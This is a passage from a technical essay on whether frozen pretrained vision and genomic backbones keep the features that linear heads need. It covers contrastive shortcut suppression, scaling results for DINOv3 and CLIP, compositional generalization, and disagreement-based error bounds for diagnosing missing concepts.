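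Contrastive pretraining, which SimCLR and MoCo use, has a different shortcut problem. The network has to match two altered copies of one image among many other images. If s⁺ is the similarity between the outputs for the two copies, and s⁻ the similarity to another image, the loss is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ],

where τ is an adjustable setting called the temperature. Anything that the two copies share and other images lack can solve this task. If each image carried a random 15-bit number, for example, that number alone would distinguish an image from all the others in a batch of 1,024 about 97% of the time.

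Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested almost exactly this by adding random numbers to images as extra channels, and also placed handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs. They found that a few bits of easy-to-learn shared information could weaken other features or prevent the network from learning them. In images with two digits of different sizes, the larger one suppressed the smaller.

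Chen, Luo and Li pretrained a network on images with eight digits of the same size, and a linear head on its features still recognised single digits with about 99% accuracy. The network lost features only when others were easier to learn, so having several objects in an image isn't a problem in itself.

Designers can remove a known shortcut by altering the copies. Random crops of an image have similar overall colours, so networks learn to match colours instead of objects unless the designers also change the colours at random. Pretraining therefore depends on someone guessing in advance which features will be shortcuts. Changing the colours also makes colour a worse feature for any later task that needs it.

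*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that the loss itself allows this kind of suppression. With very many comparison images, the loss is lowest when both copies of an image get the same output and different images are spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose colour and shape vary independently and each is already spread evenly. A network that outputs only the colour, or only the shape, then achieves the lowest possible loss, so training for longer can't guarantee that a network learns both.

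Experiments with 33 networks on the shape, texture and colour images supported this. Heads on networks with lower pretraining loss made fewer errors on colour but more on the harder concepts, shape and texture.

Robinson and colleagues changed which features the networks represented well by making the matching task harder, either with a lower temperature or with comparison images more like the original. The networks then represented shape and texture better but colour worse, because colour does not help distinguish images of the same colour. The researchers reduced this trade-off by adjusting the networks' outputs during training to weaken whichever features the networks were already using.

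*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) also studies simplicity bias as a cause of suppression in contrastive learning. Suppression may also occur in networks trained on images and captions, such as CLIP. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects suppression to reports that CLIP gives very similar features to some images with different meanings. A linear head can separate those images only by a small margin.

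### The four-distribution counterexample

Yang and colleagues constructed an example in which pretraining on a broad mixture of data that includes the task of interest isn't enough. A backbone can compute two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and the data consist of four points. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are labeled +1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) are labeled −1. Each of four subtasks uses three of these points, with half of its examples at one point and a quarter at each of the other two.

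| Subtask | Half of the examples | A quarter each | A rule that solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), positive | (0, 1) and (0, −1), negative | positive if φ₁ > 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 0), positive | (0, 1) and (0, −1), negative | positive if φ₁ < −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1), negative | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), positive | positive if φ₂ < 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, −1), negative | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), positive | positive if φ₂ > −0.5 |

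A linear head on both features can solve any one subtask perfectly, but the mixture of all four has the exclusive-or pattern, which no linear head can solve. The best linear head gets three points right and misclassifies the point with the fewest examples. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if φ₁ > 0.5" is optimal and doesn't need φ₂, so a network that keeps only the features it needs will drop φ₂.

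Heads on the remaining feature can still solve subtasks 1 and 2. In subtasks 3 and 4, the negative example has φ₁ = 0 and the positive ones have φ₁ = 1 and −1, so no single threshold separates positive from negative. The best head reaches 75% on these subtasks, but it would reach 100% if the backbone had kept both features.

The proportions of the subtasks in the pretraining data determine which feature the network keeps, but a larger share doesn't guarantee that a new head can solve a subtask. Suppose subtasks 1 to 4 make up 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the data. The rarest point is then (−1, 0), so the network keeps φ₁. A new head can still solve subtask 2, the least common, but not subtasks 3 and 4, which both had more data. If the proportions are instead 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, the network keeps φ₂.

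One of the argument's two main assumptions is that the network can't fit the mixture perfectly. Yang and colleagues say that a network with zero training error would have to learn every feature, which would make transfer trivial. Transfer would be trivial, but the network wouldn't need every feature. |φ₁| is 1 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones, so |φ₁| solves the mixture and all four subtasks without φ₂.

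This also means the failure is specific to linear heads. The information needed for subtasks 3 and 4 is present in the example but not linearly decodable, so a head with a small hidden layer can compute the absolute value from φ₁ and solve every subtask, even on the backbone that dropped φ₂. Yang and colleagues reply that a real network's features may have the same exclusive-or structure, and that a linear head can't add the missing nonlinearity. That is a fair description of a linear head on a frozen backbone, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

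The other assumption is that training removes unneeded features. The example doesn't require this, since a head that uses φ₁ can also give φ₂ a small weight without changing any answer. Yang and colleagues take the assumption from research suggesting that gradient descent with large steps, weight penalties and early stopping all favour networks with few features. Experiments on trained networks give it only partial support. Hermann and Lampinen found that unneeded features usually weakened but didn't vanish, and Qiu and colleagues found that their networks kept spurious features they no longer needed.

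Yang and colleagues make the same argument about fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change. If the changes are small, fine-tuning acts like a linear head whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. If the network dropped φ₂ only by setting its last-layer weight to zero, the derivative with respect to that weight is φ₂ itself, so fine-tuning can restore the feature. If the earlier-layer weights that compute φ₂ are also zero, the derivatives with respect to both sets of weights are zero, and small changes can't restore it.

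The paper presents the example as an early step and supports it with results from larger networks, including genomic models that small supervised networks can match. It also finds that a linear head does better on new datasets when it uses several separately pretrained backbones joined together. This finding is more directly relevant here because it suggests that each backbone had dropped features that others kept.

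## Do larger models and more data bring more concepts within reach?

If separately pretrained backbones keep different features, a single larger backbone trained on more data might keep more of them. Scaling up can increase the number of features a backbone outputs, add variety to the concepts in its pretraining data, and change how cleanly it separates those concepts in feature space. Most published comparisons change all three together, although each affects linear heads differently.

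### What extra width does

DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta, ranges from 384 features in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest. By Cover's count, a linear head can produce almost none of the possible labellings of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images on 384 features, and almost all of them on 4,096. The count assumes only that the features are in general position, so it is the same for a trained network and one with random weights.

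The additional labellings include the intended one, but also a vast number that nobody intended. On ResNet-50 features, heads that fit every label can still label the unlabelled images in any way if there are at most 2,049 images in total. With 4,096 features, that limit rises to 4,097. Up to the limit, how the heads label the unlabelled images depends on the disagreement term and the preference for small weights. Random features can encode almost any smooth property, despite the limits that Yehudai and Shamir proved, but usually in low-variance directions that heads with small weights barely use.

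### Pretrained models on Waterbirds

The first large study of how the pretrained model affects a retrained last layer used networks that are small by today's standards. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 networks with various architectures and kinds of pretraining on Waterbirds, then fitted a new linear head to each using images balanced across groups. They also fitted heads to the pretrained networks before any training on Waterbirds, which is the frozen-feature case.

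| Backbone and pretraining data | Worst-group accuracy, frozen | After training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94% | 94.3% |

ConvNeXt is a newer and larger convolutional network, and ImageNet-22k has about 22,000 categories instead of 1,000. We can't attribute the six-point improvement in the frozen column to size alone, because the architecture and the data changed too. Izmailov and colleagues note that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are categories in ImageNet-22k. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

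The frozen ResNet-50's 88.2% is well above Benoit and colleagues' best DivDis score on Waterbirds-CC, 70.5%, which came from a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining. So the original features allowed a much better head before the network had any training on birds. DivDis had no labelled images in which bird and background conflicted, whereas the head that scored 88.2% was trained on a balanced set of them.

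The two studies also differ on contrastive pretraining. DivDis reached only 22.5% when it started from SimCLRv2. Izmailov and colleagues found that supervised pretraining worked best for a ResNet-50, but contrastive methods, including SimCLR, were close behind. The comparison isn't exact, because their networks had trained on the ordinary Waterbirds images, which include some exceptions. Still, a backbone that supports a good head can be a poor starting point for diversification.

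Across the networks, average accuracy on the training distribution predicted worst-group accuracy with a new head. The relationship was roughly linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of satellite images, but not on chest X-rays. How the whole network was trained mattered much less. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with a new head was 91.1% after ordinary training and 90% after Group DRO, compared with 68.8% and 90.6% with the original heads.

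Frozen features were less adequate on the other datasets. On CelebA, the best frozen network reached 88.3%, while the best network trained on the dataset reached 92.2%. The satellite task is to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in every region of the world. Training on the satellite images improved the features of every network tested, but even then no network exceeded 50.6% accuracy in its worst region. Transferred features probably weren't enough because satellite images look very different from the photographs in ImageNet.

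### Frozen features from DINOv3

Recent image encoders are stronger, and some of their developers report results for frozen backbones at several sizes. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the DINOv3 models, trains linear heads on ordinary ImageNet photographs and also tests them on three other datasets. ImageNet-ReaL has ordinary photographs with corrected labels; ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same categories; and ObjectNet has household objects shown from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The feature counts for the S, B, L and 7B models also appear in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026).

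| Model | Parameters | Features | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 21 million | 384 | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |
| S+ | 29 million | 384 | 88.0% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| B | 86 million | 768 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| L | 300 million | 1,024 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| H+ | 840 million | 1,280 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 4,096 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

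From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by only 3.4 points on ordinary photographs, but by about 31 points on ImageNet-R and 28 on ObjectNet. Testing only on ordinary photographs would make the six backbones look nearly equivalent. *CanViT* (2026) independently trained heads on the five smaller models and matched or exceeded the published ImageNet-ReaL figures.

The number of features doesn't explain these gains. S+ has as many features as S but scores 8.4 points higher on ImageNet-R. The 7B model has more than three times as many as H+ but scores only 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-R and 0.4 higher on ObjectNet. DINOv3's L model has as many features as the L model of its predecessor, DINOv2, but scores 9 points higher on ImageNet-R and 10 higher on ObjectNet.

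Size alone doesn't explain them either. Web-DINO, another encoder with 7 billion parameters trained without labels, scored 75.6% on ImageNet-R, below the DINOv3 B model. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and learned from images with captions, but reached only 85.2%. Data and training method evidently mattered a great deal.

Meta trained the 7B DINOv3 model first, then distilled it into the smaller models by training them to reproduce its outputs. The table therefore shows how well small networks can hold features learned by a large one. Small networks pretrained independently would probably do worse. The results are encouraging for someone choosing a backbone to freeze, because H+ nearly matches the 7B model at about an eighth of the size.

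All the heads in the table were trained on ordinary photographs, so each score is a lower bound on what a linear head could achieve. With the S model, a head trained on ObjectNet labels might score far above 50.9% on ObjectNet. Scale clearly improves the chance that a head trained on ordinary images will also work on unusual ones. That matters for spurious features, but ImageNet shows its objects in varied settings, and none of these tests involved a spurious feature that was completely correlated with the label.

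Good performance on one kind of concept doesn't guarantee it on another. Perception Encoder, a Meta model trained on images with captions, matches DINOv3 on ObjectNet at size L, with 74.9% against 74.8%. But when a linear head labels each region of a scene, the average overlap with the correct regions is 39.7% for Perception Encoder and 54.9% for DINOv3. The gap is even wider for recognising individual works of art from the Metropolitan Museum. Using similarity search, the largest DINOv3 scored 55.4 out of 100, Perception Encoder 10.6 and EVA-CLIP 0.5. Captions rarely identify a particular artwork, so training on them does little to encourage features that make such differences prominent. A trained head might still find them, because it can learn which directions in the features are relevant, while similarity search can't.

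These encoders are also probably much smaller than current frontier systems. The largest in the paper's comparison has 22 billion parameters, and developers of the leading multimodal models generally don't publish parameter counts. Frozen features from those models could do better, but given the weak results for Web-DINO and EVA-CLIP, size alone is a poor basis for predicting that they would.

### Decodable concepts in an unhelpful layout

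A concept can be perfectly decodable and still be hard to learn from the available images. Suppose a backbone has one feature for each of the four combinations of animal (camel or cow) and ground, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 otherwise. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) decode the animal perfectly. But if the training images include every combination except a camel on grass, the max-margin head gives that combination's feature a weight of zero. Its output for a camel on grass is then just its constant b, which is 1/3, so it classifies the camel as a cow.

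On the toy backbone with features a and g, the same three combinations lead to the correct head. The combined features there are the sum of a part for the animal and a part for the ground, a layout called linear factorization. For any linear head, the total for a camel on grass then equals

h(camel, sand) − h(cow, sand) + h(cow, grass).

If the head gives +1 for both cows and −1 for the camel on sand, it must give −1 for the camel on grass. A suitable head exists for both backbones, but only this layout lets ordinary training find it without seeing all four combinations.

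In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested how networks develop this layout. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights to recognise two properties of simple images, such as colour and shape, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. With three values of each property and two combinations per value, the networks saw six of the nine combinations. They were nearly perfect on those six, but on the other three, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78%.

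Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With up to four times as much data, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. Each value appeared in only one combination in that experiment, so the two properties were completely correlated, which makes the result less surprising.

Adding new combinations did help. The networks passed through three stages as the share of combinations in training increased.

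| Combinations seen in training | Linear head trained on all combinations | Original heads on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the backbone supports an almost perfect head for each property, but the heads trained with the network still get many unseen combinations wrong. Uselis and colleagues measured linear factorization as the share of variation in the features that a sum of separate parts could explain. That share exceeded 0.8 only in the last stage. By the same measure, the backbone with one feature per combination scores 0.67 and the backbone with a and g scores 1.

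They also prove that with a perfect linear factorization, two combinations per value are enough to learn a head that gets every other combination right, provided the parts are linearly independent. The proof doesn't cover complete correlation. A well-organised backbone can help a head learn much more from a few exceptions to the correlation, but the head still needs some.

Four pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, did better than ResNet-50s trained from scratch, but their results varied by concept. CLIP was best at tasks involving colour, and DINOv2 at shape, size and orientation. With only two combinations per value, the best network exceeded 90% on some concepts in every dataset but did much worse on others. All of them improved when the heads were trained on more combinations, even when the heads had hidden layers. The researchers used the test images to choose the best version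 of each head, which favours high scores.

Larger web datasets won't necessarily supply the missing variety. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, but Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", rarely or never occur in it. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts, so most will stay rare in any collection of ordinary images.

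### How close are large encoders to the ideal layout?

In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study how a backbone must arrange its features for a linear head to work on every combination of concept values. They assume that heads trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all the others correctly, and that the heads' predicted probabilities do not depend on which subset was used. For concepts with two values and ordinary cross-entropy training, they prove that the features must then be a sum of one part per concept, and that changes in different concepts must move the features in directions at right angles to one another.

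The theorem gives a clear ideal to measure real networks against, but they need not reach it, because useful heads can tolerate some errors and some change between training sets. The researchers measured how much of the variation relevant to the heads fitted a sum of separate parts, after whitening the features so that a few large directions couldn't dominate. The share was between 0.4 and 0.6 across CLIP, DINO and the CLIP-like SigLIP family, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines.

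Encoders with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations when linear heads learned from 10% of the combinations and were tested on another 10%. A CLIP network with random weights had the lowest scores on both measures, despite being as wide as a trained one. Pretraining also brought the directions for different concepts closer to right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random network. These are correlations across models, so another advantage of the better encoders could have improved both scores.

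Width does set one limit. Each two-valued concept needs a hyperplane to separate its values, and k hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions. This is less than the 2ᵏ combinations of concepts whenever d is smaller than k. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. A backbone therefore needs at least as many features as there are concepts that its heads must classify correctly in every combination. For 384 features this still allows up to 384 concepts, so width is unlikely to be why a small DINOv3 model can't separate a bird from its background.

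### Images that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and co-workers looked for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are pairs of images that CLIP rates above 0.95 for similarity but DINOv2 rates below 0.6. The images in a pair often differ in something obvious to a person, such as the direction an animal is facing. When CLIP-type models had to match such images to captions, larger models and more data helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference tested.

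A trained head may still be able to learn the missing distinctions. The caption determines the weights in that test, but a trained head could use any direction in the image features, although its margin would be small. DINOv2's lower similarity shows that another training method made the differences more prominent.

CounterAnimal, from *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* by Qizhou Wang and co-workers, is closer to the cow and camel problem. It groups animal photographs by background. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% on grass. Larger CLIP models were more robust, but more web data of the same kind didn't help. The researchers picked the backgrounds by looking for drops in a CLIP model's accuracy, so the test is probably harder for CLIP than for networks trained in other ways.

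Both tests predate DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. In *DINOv3*, a linear head scored 78.6% on ObjectNet with the largest SigLIP 2 model and 71.9% with the older and much larger EVA-CLIP. Newer encoders trained with captions therefore seem to handle unusual backgrounds better, but ObjectNet doesn't test the fine distinctions in CLIP-blind pairs.

### Genomic models and small supervised networks

The case against relying on scale is stronger in genomics. Zongzhe Xu and co-workers compared pretrained models of DNA sequences with networks trained only on each task, and Yang and colleagues cite the results as evidence that large-scale pretraining misses features. The table gives some of the scores on varied genomic tasks, and a lower rank is better.

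| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data (base pairs) | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-1000G | 500 million | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 | 10.52 |
| NT-1000G | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 | 7.00 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 | 3.81 |
| NT-Multispecies | 2.5 billion | 174 billion | 0.697 | 4.08 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 | 4.69 |
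| Wide ResNet | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 | 6.83 |
| DASHA | 10.5 million | none | 0.761 | 3.69 |

NT-1000G was trained on the genomes of many people, which are nearly identical, and NT-Multispecies on the genomes of many species. The smaller multispecies model did better than the human model, although it had a fifth of the parameters and less than a hundredth of the data. Variety in the data seems to have mattered more than quantity, as it did in the experiments with colours and shapes. Making the multispecies model five times larger brought no improvement.

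Yang and colleagues write that the directly trained models consistently outperformed the pretrained ones, but their table supports this only for DASHA, a procedure that tunes the network for the task. The plain Wide ResNet scored lower than four of the ten pretrained models. DASHA's average rank was only slightly better than that of the best pretrained model, 3.69 to 3.81. One of the smallest pretrained models had the best average score of the ten.

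These results are only indirectly relevant to heads on frozen features. Researchers usually fine-tune genomic models, so a low score could come from the fine-tuning or from missing features. DASHA may also have benefited from more careful tuning. The comparison still shows that a large pretrained model isn't always the best source of features for a specialised task, even when its data come from the same field. The largest of these models has 2.5 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier language models.

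### Fractured or converging representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. As vision and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which pieces of data they treat as similar. If the hypothesis is right, small heads on large backbones should come to be able to learn similar sets of hypotheses, whichever company trained the backbone.

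Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, warn that a network can perform better without being better organised inside. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A concept is fractured if the network computes it separately in different contexts, and entangled if changing it also changes things that should be independent.

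Fracturing would make a concept harder to learn even when a suitable head exists. Suppose one feature represents an animal only by day, another represents it only at night, and each is 0 the rest of the time. A head with weights (1, 1) recovers the animal at all times. But a head trained to fit daytime photographs with the smallest possible weights uses only the first feature, so it outputs 0 at night.

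Kumar and colleagues' main experiment used very small networks that each draw one image by computing the colour at every position. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained a network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw exactly the same skull. In the evolved network, the hidden units were largely symmetrical, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and changing the weights distorted the image. The difference remained when the researchers looked at combinations of units instead of individual ones.

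They did not make this comparison inside a large model. Their evidence from large models consists of a few prompts, each tried three times. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make that mistake. GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but not words at the same positions in a sentence. This failure need not come from a fractured concept of position, because an instruction to change words competes with the model's tendency to write grammatical sentences. GPT-4o is also no longer a leading model.

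The paper also cites other groups' studies of network internals, including one that found that a model trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might eventually unify fractured concepts, but better answers can't show whether this has happened, because wide enough coverage could hide the fractures. They propose testing this by training networks to draw many skulls.

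The evidence for the convergence hypothesis comes from comparisons between real vision and language models of increasing size, so it is closer to the backbones that people freeze. What those comparisons measure is disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same closest neighbours for each item. After correcting for chance similarity, it found that the overlap between networks' neighbours still grew with model size, but a common measure of overall similarity mostly stopped growing.

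Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the highest similarity found across many layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds agreement not only on close neighbours but also on the broader pattern of which items are related, with much less agreement on exact distances.

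Exact distances matter for linear heads because they affect the margin. A concept could have a wide margin in one backbone and a narrow margin in another, even if every image has the same nearest neighbours in both. Neighbours can also be a poor guide to what heads can decode, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found with glaucoma images.

Even if backbones converged completely, the intended concept might still be out of reach. Two backbones that represent only the ground, and not the animal, would agree perfectly. If large networks all converged on features that lacked a concept, trying several of them would be less likely to reveal the gap than trying several dissimilar networks.

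The two hypotheses could also both be true, because convergence concerns how similar the networks' representations of the same data are, while fracturing concerns how a network computes them. The two skull networks, for example, differ internally but give exactly the same output for every position, so comparing their outputs would show perfect agreement. Fracturing affects a linear head on the last layer only if it shows up in the features that layer outputs. The tests on unseen combinations give more direct evidence of that than either hypothesis does, and in those tests the large encoders did better than random networks but fell well short of the ideal.

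## How can a missing concept be detected and brought within reach?

When a linear probe fails on balanced, labelled images, the backbone may lack the concept, encode it in a form that a linear head can't use, or encode it in a form it can use but with too few labels for the probe to find it. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before replacing the backbone.

### Comparing three classifiers on the same labels

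The experimenter collects labelled images in which bird and background vary independently, and holds some out for testing. She trains three classifiers on the rest: a linear head on the frozen features, a richer head on the same features (with a hidden layer, or with attention over image patches), and a copy of the whole network with all weights trainable. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of worst-group accuracy on the held-out images.

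| Linear head | Richer head | Fine-tuned network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | The concept is linearly decodable |
| low | high | high | It is present but not linearly decodable |
| low | low | high | It is absent, or in a form that neither head can use |
| low | low | low | There are too few labels, the labels are noisy, or the images don't show the concept |

To check for a shortage of labels, the experimenter can retrain each classifier on half the images. If accuracy drops noticeably, more labels would probably raise it further. When the training images well outnumber the features, comparing training and held-out accuracy is also informative. If a linear head on 2,048 features gets 80% of 20,000 training images right and 80% of the held-out ones, more labels will hardly help. They might help if training accuracy is 100% and held-out accuracy is 80%.

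Small test groups make the comparison noisy. With 50 held-out images in the worst group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly six points, so a five-point gap between two heads could easily be due to chance.

The fine-tuned network's accuracy isn't a reliable upper bound either. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained a linear head and a whole network on about 20,000 sketches of animals and objects. The linear head scored 89.4% on held-out sketches and the fine-tuned network 84.5%, possibly because the training set was too small for fine-tuning. A balanced set of a few hundred images is far smaller, so a low score after fine-tuning on it is weak evidence about the backbone. A high score is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have created the concept or may only have carried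 information from an earlier layer through to the final features.

### Why the labels must separate the two rules

Suppose a backbone represents only the ground, and every labelled image shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A head on its features can learn to classify by ground but not by animal, so the intended concept is missing only if the designers want the animal rule. The images, labels and features are the same whichever rule they want. A test that uses only these, even with unlabelled images added, therefore gives the same result in both cases and must be wrong in one.

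A labelled image of a cow on sand breaks the tie. Choosing between trained heads can take only one such image, but training a probe on thousands of features takes many more. An experimenter who has enough of them to train a good probe may not need diversification, because the probe already classifies the intended concept. The comparison of three classifiers is therefore most useful to someone who plans to reuse one backbone for many tasks and can test it on a few well-labelled concepts that resemble the important ones.

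Weaker tests are available if nobody can supply conflicting images. Kirichenko and colleagues' pictures of birds on plain grey need bird labels, but not photographs of birds in the wrong habitat. An experimenter can also edit a photograph so that only the animal changes, then measure how much the features change compared with their ordinary variation. If the features don't change at all, no head can detect the edit. Comparing two networks can reveal a gap that nobody had thought of, but only if one of them has the missing feature. For example, some pairs of images have nearly the same features in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2.

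All these tests need either a person who can recognise the concept or change it on purpose, or another network that represents it. Without either, the experimenter has to assume something about the intended rule.

### Disagreement among heads is not a substitute

Disagreement is an appealing test because it needs no labels. Suppose a backbone represents the ground and the colour of the sky, but not the animal. In the training images, cows stand on grass under a blue sky and camels stand on sand under a hazy sky. In the unlabelled images, animal, ground and sky all vary independently.

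One head can classify images by the ground and another by the sky. Both fit the labels perfectly, and their mutual information on the unlabelled images is zero, which is the ideal value for DivDis. Yet each head identifies the animal correctly only half the time. How much the heads disagree depends on which alternatives are available in the backbone's features, and the intended concept may not be among them.

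If the backbone represented only the ground, the heads couldn't be made to disagree, and the experimenter might notice this and suspect the backbone. That warning is unlikely in practice, because a backbone with thousands of features nearly always has something the heads can disagree about.

### An error bound from a linear critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how badly a classifier could do on new, unlabelled images. They start with a network trained on labelled source images and freeze its features. They then train a new linear head, called the critic, to agree with the classifier on the source images and disagree with it on the unlabelled target images. The disagreement discrepancy between a classifier h and a critic c is

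Δ(h, c) = (share of target images on which they disagree) − (share of source images on which they disagree).

If the critic were the true rule y*, every disagreement would be an error by the classifier, so

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*).

Nobody knows the true rule on the target images. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that its discrepancy is no larger than that of the critic they find, Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c). With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

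target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ],

where the source error and Δ(h, c) come from n_S source images and n_T target images. With 5,000 of each and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.05. With only 68 target images, as in some of their experiments, it is about 0.19.

The argument for the assumption is that the true rule was not chosen to make this particular classifier fail, so a critic trained to do that should usually disagree with the classifier at least as much as the true rule does. The true rule doesn't have to be linear in the features, as long as some linear critic has an equally large discrepancy.

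The toy example shows where this can go wrong. If the classifier follows the ground and makes no errors on the source images, its true error is 50% on a target that contains all combinations equally often. The table leaves out the term for sample size.

| What the features represent | Largest discrepancy of a linear critic | Bound on the error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and ground | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
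| Ground and the product a·g | 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| Ground only | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Ground and sky | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

When the animal is missing or not linearly decodable, the critic can't represent the rule that would reveal the classifier's errors, and the bound is too low. With ground and sky, the bound is correct only by luck, because the critic uses the sky and disagrees with the classifier as often as the animal rule would. A large discrepancy therefore shows that some alternative rule is reachable, but it may not be the intended one. A small discrepancy could mean that the classifier is good or that the backbone lacks the concept.

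On eleven image benchmarks, the bound held for every shift when the critic used the full features, but it differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. When the critic used only the network's output scores, one per class, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts and was off by 15 points. The most accurate competing method was off by 6.7 points but overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts.

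None of these benchmarks was designed around complete correlation. They mostly change the style of the images, where or when they were taken, or the subcategories they show. Rosenfeld and Garg also base their confidence in linear critics partly on Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining results, which were weakest when the correlation was complete and the intended feature was much more complex.

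The bound did fail under two conditions that restrict the critic. Domain-adversarial training adjusts the features so that a classifier can't distinguish source images from target images. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be turned into a classifier that separates the two sets with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so reducing that accuracy to 50% forces the discrepancy to zero, whatever the true rule is. For networks trained this way, the bound from output scores held for only 75% of shifts. Keeping only a few principal components of the features also made the bound fail for many shifts.

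Rosenfeld and Garg noticed a warning sign of too few components that can be detected without target labels. The critic learned very quickly to agree with the classifier on the source images when there were enough components, but slowly and unevenly when there were too few. They turned this into a score that roughly tracked how far the bound was above or below the true error. The score could help show that a set of features is too restrictive, but not which concept it lacks.

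### A critic that training fails to find

Training may miss a suitable critic even when one exists. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that a critic can minimize Rosenfeld and Garg's loss without maximizing the discrepancy, even when data is unlimited and the critic is fully flexible.

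The problem arises for images that occur in both source and target. The best critic disagrees with the classifier on every image that is more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, a critic that minimises the loss Marchant and colleagues analyse disagrees only on images that are more than 2(K − 1)/K times as common in the target as in the source. This factor is 1 for two classes, which is correct, but 1.97 for the 65 classes of Office-Home, so the critic disagrees too rarely and the bound can come out too low.

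With their replacement loss, Marchant and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Their analysis is also relevant to diversification, because D-BAT's objective is a version of the same quantity, with its second model as the critic. If training with a poor loss misses a rule that is within reach, the result looks the same as if the backbone lacked that rule.

Mishra and Liu's *ODD* (2025) deals with the overlap by requiring less disagreement where source and target are similar. On synthetic two-dimensional data, the method selected a different critic and gave a tighter bound. Marchant and colleagues prove that this loss can also miss the maximum.

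### Fine-tuning as a larger set of fixed features

If a backbone lacks a concept, the obvious remedy is to stop freezing it. But light fine-tuning acts like a linear head on the network's derivatives, as Yang and colleagues argue. If each weight wⱼ moves by a small amount dⱼ, the output is approximately

f(x; w + d) ≈ f(x; w) + Σ dⱼ · ∂f(x; w)/∂wⱼ.

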